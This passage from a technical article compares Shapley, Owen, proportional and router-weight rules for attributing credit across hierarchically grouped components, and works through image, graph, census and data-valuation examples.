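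Kamijo considers it a merit that component 2 receives a share, and criticizes the Owen value using Game P with the players renumbered. Without component 3, neither component 1 nor component 2 can achieve anything, so the two are interchangeable in the game their group plays alone. Kamijo's axiom of internal equity requires equal scores for such members, and the Owen value violates it by giving them 1/2 and 0. The null-player axiom must then be weakened to guarantee a null player zero only if its group adds the same amount to any set of other groups as it achieves alone. Kamijo compares such groups to mutual-aid societies.

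Calvo and Gutiérrez defend Kamijo's rule with a solidarity axiom: when an outsider arrives or leaves, the scores of all members of a group must change by the same amount. In one version of their example, a group has one member with nine left gloves and another with nine right gloves. An outsider has one of each, and the value of a set is the number of pairs it can make. The Owen value and Kamijo's rule both give each group member 4.5. When a second outsider arrives with one left glove, the group's total stays at 9, but the Owen value now gives the member with left gloves 4.25 and the member with right gloves 4.75, because left gloves have become easier to replace. Kamijo's rule still gives each of them 4.5.

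A married couple, the example Calvo and Gutiérrez use, might prefer solidarity. Solidarity is a poor fit for attribution, where it is useful to know that one component has become easier to replace. An engineer who saw a score of 1/4 for component 2 in Game P might keep paying to run a model that never affects the result. Both rules are efficient, additive and fair between groups, so the choice between them depends only on how they treat members within a group, and the null-player axiom is a reason to choose Owen's.

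### What the tree saves

Restricting the orders also reduces the number of coalitions that someone has to run. With two levels, at any moment at most one group is partly present, while each of the others is either complete or absent. Mei and Lin use this to bound the number of distinct coalitions by

$$2^m+2^{m-1}\sum_{g=1}^{m}\bigl(2^{|G_g|}-2\bigr).$$

For three tiers of six models, the bound is 752 coalitions, compared with 262,144 for the flat value. Including the subgroups one level further down and counting the same way gives 368. Running these 368 coalitions, except the empty one, on Armstrong's 880 problems would take about 323,000 coalition runs, compared with 231 million for the flat value.

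The reduction in the number of coalitions depends on the shape of the tree. A balanced binary tree with $n$ leaves requires about $\tfrac23n^2$ coalitions, but a tree that splits off one leaf at a time requires all $2^n$. Games P and Q have a tree of the second kind, so their four admissible orders pass through all eight coalitions.

Mei and Lin point out that the saving comes from adopting a different rule, which the structure of the system has to justify, rather than from calculating Shapley values faster. They recommend choosing the groups before looking at any scores, since the choice affects the result.

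### Image explanations

The saving matters a great deal for image classifiers, where the components are tens of thousands of pixels. Here $v(S)$ is the classifier's score for a label when a neutral colour or an average covers every pixel outside $S$. The widely used SHAP software can calculate nested values on a tree that it builds by repeatedly cutting the image into rectangles. The cuts do not depend on what is in the picture, and two methods from 2026 try to improve on such trees.

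*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) builds a binary tree by starting with single pixels and repeatedly merging the pair of neighbouring regions that minimizes a combination of colour range, area and perimeter. The calculation then starts from the whole image and splits regions until it reaches a limit of 100, 500 or 1,000 model evaluations. Pixels in an unsplit region share that region's score equally.

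The ShapBPT paper compares its method with the rectangular tree, LIME and several gradient-based methods on photographs from ImageNet-S50 and MS-COCO, faces from CelebA and pictures of damaged hazelnuts from MVTec. ShapBPT did best overall, although the rectangular tree was slightly ahead on one measure in the main ImageNet test. In a check on 100 images, removing colour from the merging rule reduced the best overlap with the true object by 24%, and removing the perimeter reduced it by 4%.

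Many of these tests give a map a higher score for matching the object's outline, which favours a tree that follows edges even if the classifier relied on the background. One experiment avoids this with an artificial classifier whose score is the fraction of the object's pixels that are visible. Each pixel then adds the same amount in every order, so the flat and nested values agree and the correct answer is known for any tree. ShapBPT came closer to that answer than the rectangular tree at each evaluation budget, which is good evidence that its tree finds the relevant region in fewer evaluations.

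Rashid and colleagues also asked 20 graduate students to rank the maps of four methods on four images, from most to least helpful.

| Method | Ranked first | Mean rank | *p*-value against ShapBPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 | – |
| GradCAM | 33% | 2.41 | 0.079 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 | 0.092 |
| Rectangular tree | 6% | 3.24 | 0.00008 |

Only the difference from the rectangular tree is significant at the 5% level. That comparison uses the same rule on a different tree, so it shows that the choice of tree matters to readers, but it isn't evidence that the nested value is better than the flat one.

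Rashid and colleagues describe the method as consistent with Shapley's axioms. Efficiency does hold at any budget, because each split divides a region's score without changing the total. The null-player axiom can fail in regions that the algorithm has not split. If it stopped before opening group $A$ in Game P, component 2 would get 1/4, as under Kamijo's rule. Additivity can fail too, since the main text describes an algorithm that next splits the region with the largest total, which depends on the game. Suppose it opens $A$ in P + Q but not in P or Q. Component 2 then gets 1/4 in each of the three games, when additivity would require 1/2 in the sum. (The paper's pseudocode chooses regions by their weight in the formula instead, which would preserve additivity.)

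Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, use the classifier to help build their tree. An edge detector divides the image into segments, and the method then merges neighbouring segments that the classifier scores similarly when each is shown alone. They want a classifier that recognizes a dog in one segment to also recognize one in any larger segment containing the first. Their proof that the tree achieves this assumes that a merged segment's score is the average of its parts' scores, which need not be true when the parts interact.

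The evaluation of O-Shap covered five image datasets, including brain scans, and a table of census data. On ImageNet-S50, O-Shap's average overlap with the true object was 0.34, compared with 0.28 for SHAP and 0.22 for h-SHAP, another hierarchical method. O-Shap did worse than SHAP at matching the object's bounding box, scoring 0.47 against 0.61.

Zhou and colleagues' claims about speed need more care. A tree that splits 50 features two, five and five ways has 9,724 distinct coalitions, not the 4,096 evaluations they count, though this is still tiny compared with $2^{50}$, or about $1.1\times10^{15}$. With 224 × 224 pixels, even a balanced binary tree would need about 1.7 billion evaluations, so the reported 2.52 seconds per image cannot be for an exact calculation down to the pixel. O-Shap's running time also grows faster than SHAP's in their measurements, although they say it grows much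 more slowly. Going from 32 × 32 to 256 × 256 pixels multiplied O-Shap's time by ten, from 0.32 to 3.19 seconds, and SHAP's by only 2.6, from 1.64 to 4.19.

### Which axioms O-Shap satisfies

Zhou and colleagues state that the Owen value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, linearity and two axioms of their own. Games P and Q show that this claim is false as worded.

Their group symmetry axiom requires equal scores for two members of a group that are interchangeable when only members of that group are present. This is the same as Kamijo's internal equity, and the Owen value fails it in Game P. Their group dummy axiom requires a score of zero for every member of a group that, as a whole, never changes the result. The Owen value fails this axiom in the game P − Q, which has value 1 when components 1 and 3 are present without 2, and 0 otherwise. Group $A$ as a whole never changes the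 result, because component 2 cancels what component 1 adds, but by additivity the Owen value is $(1/4,\,-1/4,\,0)$. Dividing each group's Shapley value equally among its members, a rule Kamijo also discusses, satisfies all four axioms. The axioms also don't require equal totals for interchangeable groups.

Zhou and colleagues also give a mistaken reason for replacing the null-player axiom. They argue that it would assign zero to a pixel whose neighbours carry the same information, but a null player must add nothing to any set, including sets that lack those neighbours. If either of two pixels alone is enough for the classifier, neither is null, and the flat Shapley value gives them 1/2 each. The formulas for the weights also contain a misprint, multiplying by a binomial coefficient instead of dividing by it.

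None of this invalidates the experiments. If the software calculates the Owen value, then Owen's axioms hold for any fixed tree. But O-Shap's tree varies with the classifier's scores. Two classifiers can get different trees for the same image, and their average can get a third, so the average's attributions may not equal the average of theirs. ShapBPT avoids this by building its tree from the image alone. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Dimensions of Power* that group scores from different partitions are not directly comparable, because changing the partition changes the game.

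### Events and their features

In some systems, the data already come in groups. In *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values*, Sussek and Heindorf (2026) study neural networks that predict links from a record of timestamped events, such as who edited which Wikipedia page and when. One of their methods gives each past event a Shapley value. Another divides an event's score among its features, its timestamp and the node it came from. Flat Shapley values for the features would not in general add up to the event's score, so Sussek and Heindorf treat each event as a group and use the Owen value.

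They estimate it through the inner game (which they call the "two-step" formulation, though it is unrelated to Kamijo's rule). The method samples $k$ sets of other events and $l$ sets of the event's own features, and runs the network on each combination. The number of runs grows with $k\times l$, whereas an exact calculation would need a number that grows exponentially with the numbers of events and features. Sampling weakens the guarantee that the two levels agree, because the feature scores add up to this method's own estimate of the event's value, which can differ from the event-level method's estimate based on other samples.

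Sussek and Heindorf compared the methods with two earlier ones, TempME and TGNN-Explainer, on data from Wikipedia, Reddit and an online course, and on an artificial dataset. They measured how well a small selection of the highest-scoring inputs reproduced the network's prediction. The feature-level method had an average rank of 1.58 and the event-level method 2.19, ahead of TempME at 2.92 and TGNN-Explainer at 3.31. But on Wikipedia, scoring the features of one event took about 50 seconds, while the event-level method produced a whole explanation in 1.8 seconds, so they calculated feature scores only for the top three events.

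Scoring events and features together also exposed a bug. On the artificial data, a popular network called TGAT learned to predict the absolute time, although its inputs were supposed to include only the gaps between events, which were always 1. The event-level scores pointed to one event, and the feature-level scores assigned most of its credit to the node it came from, whose features were all zero. That node had no earlier neighbours. Sussek and Heindorf found that the code filled the empty places with dummy events dated to time zero, so the network could get the absolute time from the gap between a dummy event and the present.

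## The case for multiplying shares down the tree

The flat and nested Shapley values both require running the system with components missing. BOHM, a method Armstrong published in May 2026, needs no such runs. It applies to systems whose routers learn from experience where to send tasks, and it derives credit from the routers' existing weights.

Each router has one weight for each of its children. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and most of the time the router picks a child at random with these probabilities. A node's score is its path product, the product of the weights on the way down to it:

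$$a(x)=\prod_{g\to h\text{ on the path to }x}w_{g,h},\qquad a(\text{root})=1.$$

Suppose the root gives group $A$ a weight of 0.60 and group $B$ a weight of 0.40, and the router inside $A$ gives 0.70 to component 1 and 0.30 to component 2. Component 1 then scores $0.60\times0.70=0.42$, component 2 scores $0.60\times0.30=0.18$, and component 3, the only member of $B$, scores 0.40. The scores of components 1 and 2 add up to group $A$'s score, $0.42+0.18=0.60$.

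Apart from some random exploration, a node's path product is the probability that the next task will reach it. A component's credit is therefore the share of the work the system would currently give it, which may not match what the component contributes.

### Why every cut adds up to 1

Refinement consistency holds because the weights at each group sum to 1. Each child $h$ of a group $g$ scores $a(g)\,w_{g,h}$, so the children's scores sum to $a(g)$, and replacing a group with its children never changes a cut's total. The root alone is a cut with a total of 1, and we can reach every other cut from it through such replacements, so by induction every cut sums to 1. The same induction starting from $g$ shows that any finer breakdown of $g$ sums to $a(g)$.

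This proof uses only the fact that each router's weights sum to 1, so it would work just as well for made-up weights. In Armstrong's system all the weights at a router start out equal, so before the first task each of the 18 models scores 1/18, and the scores are already efficient (in the sense of shares) and consistent. Judging how good the components are requires knowing how the weights were produced.

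### How a router learns its weights

In each round, the routers send a task down the tree to a single leaf, which succeeds or fails. At every router on the path, a success moves the chosen child's weight 5% of the way towards 1 and shrinks its siblings' weights by 5%. After a failure, the chosen child loses 5% of its weight, which is added to its siblings' weights in proportion to their size. For example, if two children have weights of 0.60 and 0.40, a success by the first changes them to 0.62 and 0.38, and a failure changes them to 0.57 and 0.43. Each router ignores the weights in 5% of its choices and picks a child uniformly at random, so that children with low weights are still tried occasionally.

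If the children have fixed success rates, the weights drift towards values at which the expected gains and losses balance. Armstrong proved a formula for these values in an earlier paper, and a short calculation recovers it. Let a router have $b$ children with success rates $p_1,\dots,p_b$, let $\eta$ be the learning rate (here 0.05), and ignore exploration. When the router picks child $i$, the weight $w_i$ changes on average by

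$$\eta\,[\,p_i(1-w_i)-(1-p_i)w_i\,]=\eta\,(p_i-w_i).$$

When it picks a sibling $j$, the average change in $w_i$ is $\eta\,w_i(w_j-p_j)/(1-w_j)$. The router picks each child with a probability equal to its weight, so the changes balance when

$$w_i(p_i-w_i)+w_i\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{w_j(w_j-p_j)}{1-w_j}=0.$$

Dividing by $w_i$ and adding the missing $j=i$ term to both sides gives

$$\frac{w_i-p_i}{1-w_i}=\sum_{j=1}^{b}\frac{w_j(w_j-p_j)}{1-w_j}.$$

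The right-hand side is the same for every child. Calling it $c$ and solving for $w_i$ gives the equilibrium weights, and $c$ follows because they must sum to 1:

$$w_i=\frac{p_i+c}{1+c},\qquad c=\frac{1-\sum_j p_j}{b-1}.$$

The formula is easier to read in terms of failure rates. Writing $f_i=1-p_i$, it becomes

$$w_i=1-(b-1)\,\frac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j}.$$

With two children, each child's weight is the *other* child's share of the failures. Success rates of 80% and 60% mean failure rates of 20% and 40%, so the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. Exploration at Armstrong's rate lowers the first weight from 0.667 to 0.661.

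The formula gives valid weights only if it makes none of them zero or negative. This is the interiority condition, and it restricts the weakest child:

$$p_{\min}>\frac{\sum_j p_j-1}{b-1}.$$

With two children, this only requires that neither succeeds every time. With three, the weakest child's success rate must exceed the sum of the other two rates minus 1. The more children there are, the closer their success rates must be, because if $b$ children have an average success rate of $\bar p$, the weakest must be less than $(1-\bar p)/(b-1)$ below that average. If ten children average 50%, the weakest must succeed more than 44.4% of the time.

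### What the equilibrium guarantees among siblings

When the condition holds, the formula satisfies symmetry, meaning that siblings with equal success rates get equal weights. Since $1+c$ is positive, a sibling with a higher success rate also gets a higher weight, which Armstrong calls monotonicity. This property compares components within one system, whereas strong monotonicity in game theory compares one component's scores in two games.

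Armstrong calls the third property weak suppression: a child whose success rate is below its siblings' average (counting itself) gets less than an equal share. The average of the weights is $1/b$, and the formula is linear in $p_i$, so

$$w_i-\frac1b=\frac{p_i-\bar p}{1+c}.$$

The left side is negative exactly when $p_i$ is below the average.

Weak suppression replaces the null-player axiom with a much weaker requirement. If one of two siblings succeeds on 80% of tasks and the other always fails, the second still gets $0.2/1.2=1/6$ of the group's credit, because the first sibling's failures keep shifting the router's weight back to the second. If both always fail, each gets half.

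The method can also be too harsh. If three siblings have success rates of 90%, 80% and 60%, the interiority condition requires more than 70% from the third. Without exploration, the third weight therefore falls towards zero while the others settle at 2/3 and 1/3. Exploration raises it to only about 0.06. A component that is right most of the time gets far less than the 1/6 that went to one that was never right, because the weights measure how a component compares with its own siblings. When two siblings both fall below the threshold, the formula doesn't distinguish between them, even if one is clearly better.

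All three properties apply only to siblings. The routers would converge to the earlier weights of 0.42, 0.18 and 0.40 if components 1, 2 and 3 succeeded 70%, 30% and 37% of the time. Component 3 would get almost as much credit as component 1, although it succeeds about half as often, because it is the only component in its group. In less balanced trees, a worse component can get more credit than a better one in another branch.

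### How close real weights come

A running router never quite reaches the equilibrium, because each new result moves the weights again. Armstrong tested how much this matters on an artificial tree with nine leaves in three groups of three, running 30,000 rounds with each of 20 random seeds. The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between the leaves' scores and their true success rates was 0.832. Kendall's $\tau$ is the fraction of pairs in the right order minus the fraction in the wrong order, so about three of the 36 pairs were in the wrong order. The best leaf came first with every seed, and the worst leaf scored 0.010, far below an equal share of 0.111.

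In the symmetry test, the largest departure from an equal share was 0.030, which is small in absolute terms but more than a quarter of 0.111, so a reader should not make much of a difference of that size between two scores. When the true success rates differed by less than 0.03, the rank correlation was around zero, but the scores stayed close to equal and did not systematically favour the worse component.

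Some of the instability comes from the learning rate. At 5% per update, the effect of any one result on a router's weights halves after about 14 more updates, so the weights mostly reflect the last few dozen tasks. They also adjust quickly, taking a median of 25 rounds when Armstrong changed the leaves' success rates during a run. A lower learning rate would make the scores steadier but slower to adjust.

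Errors in judging success matter less than one might expect, until they become frequent. If a fraction $q$ of the results are flipped, a success rate of $p$ appears as $q+(1-2q)p$, so every gap between two components is multiplied by $1-2q$. The correlation in this experiment was 0.78 with no flips, 0.49 with 30% of the results flipped, and 0.07 with 45% flipped.

Averaging scores over several routers helps a lot. In another nine-leaf test, single runs had an average correlation of 0.569, while the scores averaged over 20 runs put all nine leaves in the right order. But an operator usually has only one router, so the single-run figure is a better guide to how accurate the scores read from its weights will be.

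### Reading one router at four levels

The method's main attraction is that one set of weights yields scores at every level of the tree. To test this on a tree someone else had drawn, Armstrong used the US Census Bureau's division of the country into four regions, nine divisions, 51 states (counting the District of Columbia) and smaller areas within them. The data came from about 4.8 million adults aged 25 to 64 in the 2022 American Community Survey. Armstrong measured an area's quality by its residents' average income relative to the poverty line, then converted this by rank into a success rate between 5% and 95%. A simulated router then made 50,000 choices among 475 areas, with a random success or failure each time.

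| Level | Nodes | Rank correlation, single router | Rank correlation, scores averaged over 20 routers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 4 | 0.283 | 0.333 |
| Division | 9 | 0.417 | 0.722 |
| State | 51 | 0.323 | 0.533 |
| Area | 475 | 0.351 | 0.686 |

The averaged scores are quite informative at the three lower levels. At the division level, they order 31 of 36 pairs correctly. The four regions form only six pairs, which is too few to draw a conclusion from. The correlation of 0.333 there means that four pairs are ordered correctly and two are not.

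The single routers did much worse. A correlation of 0.351 means that about a third of the pairs of areas were in the wrong order. In a separate test, Armstrong ran the same 475-area tree for 150 million rounds, 3,000 times as many, and the correlation for a single router rose only to 0.404. Since averaging 20 short runs did better than one long run, much of the error probably comes from weights that keep fluctuating. Averaging one router's weights over time might reduce it with little extra computation.

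The interiority condition is also a problem. At at least half of the routers in this tree, the success rates of the best and worst siblings differed by 0.636 or more. Ten siblings with an average success rate of 0.5 cannot differ by that much and still satisfy the condition, and Armstrong kept up to ten areas per state. Many of the weaker areas must therefore have had weights close to zero, where small random changes alter their order. The totals still added up exactly at every level, because that part of the theory doesn't depend on the equilibrium.

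Other datasets gave similar results. For S&P 500 companies, grouped by sector and sub-industry and scored by average daily returns, the averaged correlations were between 0.59 and 0.62 at all three levels, and the single-run figures were between 0.26 and 0.30. For schools, grouped by country and scored by pupils' mathematics results, a single router reached 0.310 on 1,567 schools but only 0.039 on 21,629, where siblings were often almost identical.

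None of these studies involved a router that anyone used. Anyone with the survey data could rank the states directly by averaging, so the Census study tests only whether learned weights retain a known ranking at several levels. Armstrong also argues that Shapley scores would need a separate calculation for each level. That is true of the group game but not of the flat value, whose leaf scores can be added up to score the higher levels. The advantage over the flat value is that the router needs less computation. Armstrong estimates that sampling 500 arrival orders of 475 areas would take 237,500 evaluations, while a router that is already running has its weights without any extra evaluations.

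A telecom study in the revised version of Armstrong's paper gives a better reason to read scores above the leaves. Mobile networks consist of cells, the areas that individual antennas serve, which belong to sites and then to regions. Armstrong found that the scores for sites or regions usually had a clearer structure than those for cells. This is useful to an engineer who would otherwise look only at cells. But a clear pattern in the weights only shows what the router has learned, and a router can learn to give a large weight to the wrong site.

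### Which systems have such weights

The method needs weights built up from past successes, which many systems called routers don't keep. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network computes new weights from each token. In many agent systems, a language model chooses the next agent by writing its name. Armstrong proposes placing the learning router on top of such a system, where it can learn from the outcomes. The scores then describe the added router, which matters if the original system still makes the decisions.

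The weights also don't depend on the task, so they average over different kinds of work. Armstrong gives an example with four services whose average success rates over text, code and mathematics all lie between 40% and 60%. They look similar overall, but three of them are each right 90% of the time on one kind of task. With a separate router for each kind, the best service got between 77% and 82% of the credit. An operator can use separate routers wherever the tasks are easy to sort, but each router then has fewer results to learn from.

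### What changed between the two versions

The first version of Armstrong's paper presents the method as a complement to the Shapley value and lists its properties as efficiency, monotonicity, symmetry and weak suppression. It says the method does not satisfy additivity and recommends Shapley methods to anyone who needs that property. The list resembles Shapley's, but only efficiency holds for all weights. The others require settled weights, fixed success rates and the interiority condition, and they apply only to comparisons between siblings.

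The revision relies on cut efficiency (every cut has the same total) and refinement consistency, the two properties that the induction proves. Both versions treat the scores as a description of the router's learned preferences and leave counterfactual value to the Shapley value. But the revision makes a weaker claim about the scores, which is much easier to defend because it holds after any number of rounds, regardless of how good the routing is.

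Because the revised properties make a smaller claim, they don't show whether a component is worth keeping. An untrained router satisfies both of them as well as a trained one does. They are the right properties for a maintainer who wants to know where the system sends its work and how that breaks down by group.

### The same idea for games

A router that sends each task to one leaf cannot learn how components perform together. In Games P and Q no component achieves anything alone, so every success rate would be zero and the weights would stay equal. The path products would be $(1/4,\,1/4,\,1/2)$ in both games, even though component 2 is useless in P. In games like these, the shares to be multiplied have to be computed from $v$.

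Alonso Meijide and Carreras Escobar (2011), in *The proportional coalitional Shapley value*, proposed a rule that does this, the proportional group value. Each group first gets its Shapley value in the group game, as it would under Owen's rule. Its members then divide that amount in proportion to their flat Shapley values. For a component $i$ in group $G_k$,

$$\pi_i(v)=\mathrm{Sh}_k(\text{group game})\cdot\frac{\varphi_i(v)}{\sum_{j\in G_k}\varphi_j(v)},$$

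and null players get zero. Dividing by $v(N)$ turns this into a path product, with the group's share of the whole multiplied by the member's share of the group.

In Game P, group $A$ gets 1/2. Its members have flat scores of 1/2 and 0, so component 1 gets the group's entire share and the result is $(1/2,\,0,\,1/2)$. In Game Q, group $A$ again gets 1/2, but its members have equal flat scores, so the result is $(1/4,\,1/4,\,1/2)$. Both results match the Owen value.

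The two rules split the adventurers' gold differently. Under the flat value, Ren and Azel get 350 and 450 gold pieces, 800 in total. When they form a group, it gets 950. Owen's rule gives each of them 75 more, for 425 and 525. The proportional rule raises both by the same percentage, to about 416 and 534.

Alonso Meijide and Carreras Escobar say their rule extends the Shapley value in two ways, because it uses that value both between groups and within them. They characterize it with axioms close to those for the Owen value and apply it to bankruptcy and voting. The reason for dividing in proportion to the flat scores is clearer from a related rule that divides only what each group can earn alone (Alonso-Meijide, Carreras and colleagues, 2014, *The proportional partitional Shapley value*).

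In one of their examples, villages must form a union of at least 5,000 inhabitants to get a health centre. Two villages, with 4,230 and 1,355 people, qualify together but not alone. They are therefore interchangeable in the two-player game, and the ordinary Shapley value would put the centre halfway between them. But the larger village could have qualified with any of its four neighbours, while the smaller one had fewer options. Their flat Shapley values over all five villages are 4/12 and 1/12, so the proportional rule places the centre four times as close to the larger village.

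Kamijo's axiom of internal equity takes the opposite view and would treat the two villages equally. The proportional view seems better for attribution, because a maintainer wants to know, among other things, what a component can do with partners outside its group. Owen's rule also considers outside partners, but it counts each outside group as a block, so the division inside one group can depend on how other people have grouped the rest.

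A glove game shows how large this effect can be. Two players own a right glove each and four own a left glove each, and a set of players is worth the number of pairs it can make. Group $A$ contains both right gloves and one left glove. Alonso-Meijide and colleagues give flat scores of 11/15 for each right glove and 2/15 for each left glove. They also give the Owen values for three ways of grouping the other left gloves. The proportional scores follow from both.

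| Other three left gloves | Owen: each right glove in $A$ | Owen: left glove in $A$ | Proportional: each right glove in $A$ | Proportional: left glove in $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| A pair and a single | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| All together | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.13 |

Under Owen's rule, a right glove in $A$ receives 3 times as much as the left glove when the outsiders are separate and 1.75 times as much when they merge. Under the proportional rule, the ratio is 5.5 however the outsiders are grouped, and regrouping them changes only the total to be divided within $A$.

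Someone who chose the Owen value because it excludes some orders will object that the proportional rule brings those orders back through the ratio of flat scores. The rule also loses the computational savings from excluding them and, unlike the Owen value, is not additive.

The rule is also limited to monotonic games, in which adding a component never lowers the value. In such a game every component that is not null has a positive flat score, so the denominator is zero only if the whole group is null. Without this restriction the proportions can stop making sense. If two members have flat scores of 0.3 and −0.2 and their group gets 0.2, their shares are 3 and −2, and they receive 0.6 and −0.4. Negative scores occur in real systems, including for two of the tools in Armstrong's second experiment, so anyone using the rule should check for them first.

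### Path products in graphs

Multiplying shares along paths also works in graphs that are not trees. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes how to draw a language model's computation on a single prompt as an attribution graph, after replacing parts of the model with a more interpretable substitute. The nodes include the input tokens, the internal features they activate and the possible outputs, and an edge's weight measures the direct effect of one node on another. These graphs can have millions of edges, so researchers remove nodes with little influence on the output.

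To measure this influence, they first drop the signs of the edge weights and scale the edges that enter each node so that they sum to 1. Write $A_{ts}$ for the scaled weight of the edge from $s$ to $t$. A path's strength is the product of the scaled weights along it, and a node's influence on an output $o$ is the sum over all the paths that connect them:

$$I(s)=\bigl(A+A^2+A^3+\cdots\bigr)_{os}.$$

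The entry in $A^k$ sums over the paths with exactly $k$ edges. The graph has no cycles, so the series ends after finitely many terms. In a tree there is only one path from the root to each node, so the sum reduces to a path product like Armstrong's.

Suppose an output depends on two features with edge weights of 3 and −1, which become shares of 3/4 and 1/4. If the first feature depends equally on tokens $x$ and $y$, and the second depends only on $x$, then $x$ has an influence of $\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac14=\tfrac58$ and $y$ has $\tfrac38$, which add up to 1. Influences also add up to 1 over any set of nodes that every path from the inputs to the output crosses exactly once, by the same argument as for cuts of a tree.

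Dropping the signs makes this a poor measure of credit, but it is still a sensible way to decide what to keep in the drawing. Suppose $x$ raises the output through one feature and lowers it equally through another, while $y$ acts on the output directly with the same strength. Each of the three routes gets a share of 1/3, so $x$ has an influence of 2/3, twice that of $y$. Under the graph's arithmetic, however, the two effects of $x$ cancel, so removing $x$ would not change the output.

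## Equal treatment of leaves or equal treatment of groups

The three approaches differ first on whether the tree should affect a leaf's credit. It has no effect under the flat Shapley value but can have one under the nested value. Game Q shows that no rule can satisfy both positions.

### Why no rule has both symmetries

Leaf symmetry requires equal scores for interchangeable leaves, and group symmetry requires equal totals for interchangeable groups. Suppose an efficient and refinement-consistent rule satisfies both. All three leaves are interchangeable in Game Q, so each gets 1/3 and group $A$'s total is 2/3. But groups $A$ and $B$ are also interchangeable, since both are required for the result, so each group's total is 1/2. Group $A$'s total can't be both 2/3 and 1/2, so no such rule exists.

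The proof uses a single game, so giving up additivity doesn't resolve the conflict. The same conflict arises on any tree where two groups with the same parent have different numbers of leaves, with Q replaced by the game that requires every leaf.

In a balanced tree, groups at the same level have the same size, so an equal split among the models satisfies all four conditions. In Armstrong's tree of three tiers with six models each, this rule gives every model $v(N)/18$, including those that contribute nothing. The null-player axiom excludes it. If solving a problem requires two particular models from the strong tier and one from the middle tier, leaf symmetry gives the strong tier 2/3 and group symmetry gives it 1/2.

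So at least one condition has to go. Most authors keep refinement consistency and give up one of the symmetries.

### Giving up group symmetry

The flat value keeps leaf symmetry. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) defend this choice in *Faithful Group Shapley Value* for training data contributed by companies, where each leaf is a single example and each group is a company. Their faithfulness axiom requires a group's score to stay the same however the rest of the data is divided into groups. They prove that the only rule satisfying this axiom and versions of Shapley's four axioms is the one that gives each group the sum of its leaves' Shapley values.

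A short argument shows why. Put every example in a group of its own. The axioms then reduce to Shapley's, so example $i$ gets $\varphi_i$, and by faithfulness it gets $\varphi_i$ in every other partition where it stands alone. Now merge some examples into a group $S$ and leave the others single. By efficiency, $S$ gets what the others leave over:

$$v(N)-\sum_{i\notin S}\varphi_i=\sum_{i\in S}\varphi_i.$$

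Faithfulness then fixes this total for $S$ regardless of how the others are grouped. The symmetry axiom in the theorem covers only groups of equal size whose members match one for one. Full group symmetry would make the axioms contradictory, as Game Q shows.

The practical reason to want faithfulness is to prevent what Lee and colleagues call a shell company attack. When whole groups are the players, a company can sometimes earn more by registering its data under several names. In Q, the owner of components 1 and 2 gets 1/2 if it registers them as one group and 2/3 if it registers them as two.

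Whether splitting pays depends on the game. Suppose three components are interchangeable and any $k$ of them produce $v_k$. The owner of two gets $(v_2+v_3-v_1)/2$ with one group and $2v_3/3$ with two, so splitting gains

$$\frac{v_3-3v_2+3v_1}{6}.$$

The gain is 1/6 both in Q and when any single component is enough. When any two are enough, it is −1/3, because the owner of two components, when treated as one group, controls the whole result. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that, for randomly drawn data, the gain from splitting is positive on average if the corresponding third difference of the model's performance is always positive. They argue that this condition fits learning curves that level off.

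They also tried the attack on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, after fine-tuning it on 30 logo images from each of four brands. For Google and Sprite, splitting each brand's 30 images into groups of 20 and 10 raised its share under the group game. Both brands then received more credit than Vodafone for images the model produced when asked for a Vodafone logo. The summed leaf scores stayed roughly the same.

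In another test, Lee and colleagues grouped 442 diabetes patients in seven ways by sex, age and body mass index, and measured how much each group's data improved a prediction model. Under the group game, the young, the middle-aged and the old each ranked first in at least one grouping, whereas the young always ranked first under the summed scores. The summed result had to be stable, apart from sampling error, because the same leaf scores add up to the same totals. The reversals under the group game are more informative because they show that the choice of grouping can change a conclusion drawn from real data.

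### Giving up leaf symmetry

The opposite problem appears in Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), *Why Groups Matter*, which studies credit scoring. In their example, $x_1$ counts an applicant's payments that are less than three months overdue, $x_2$ counts those more than three months overdue, and $x_3$ is income. The model is

$$f=\sigma(-10+x_1+2x_2+x_3),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The applicant has the values $(0, 40, 20)$, and an absent feature counts as zero. Either $x_2$ or $x_3$ alone brings the output close to 1, while $x_1$ adds nothing. The flat scores are therefore about $(0,\,1/2,\,1/2)$, and the two payment features together get 1/2.

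Now suppose the bank records the total number of overdue payments and the number more than three months overdue. The applicant's values become $(40, 40, 20)$, and the rewritten model $\sigma(-10+\tilde x_1+\tilde x_2+x_3)$ gives every applicant the same output as before. But any one of the three features is now enough to bring this applicant's output close to 1, so each scores about 1/3 and the payment features together get 2/3. The group game gives the payment features 1/2 in both versions, because it includes or removes the whole payment record at once. Chen and colleagues prove that group scores stay the same under every reversible rewriting of the features within a group.

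Some of the coalitions used to compute the 2/3 also describe impossible applicants. The coalition containing only $\tilde x_2$, for example, describes an applicant with 40 long-overdue payments out of a total of zero. Equal treatment of leaves has little appeal when the leaves are columns that an analyst could have defined differently.

The flat value thus depends on how people draw the leaves but not on how they group them, and the reverse is true of a group's score in the group game. The better choice is the one that depends on the boundaries that are harder to move. A company can easily register a subsidiary, but it cannot easily turn one photograph into two useful ones. It can copy other people's photographs, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent this. In the bank's case, the columns are easy to change, but the payment record as a whole is not.

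Naudot and colleagues treat a group as an inseparable unit when its members can join coalitions only together. This is a good test of whether group symmetry should apply. Two models that a vendor supplies only under one contract pass it, but models that merely share a heading in an analyst's report do not. The nested value can then divide the credit between the two models under contract.

Zhou and colleagues offer a weaker reason for limiting leaf symmetry to groups. They argue that image classifiers respond differently to pixels in different positions, so two pixels are rarely interchangeable. If so, leaf symmetry rarely applies to pixels, and it does no harm where it doesn't apply.

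### Weighting groups by size

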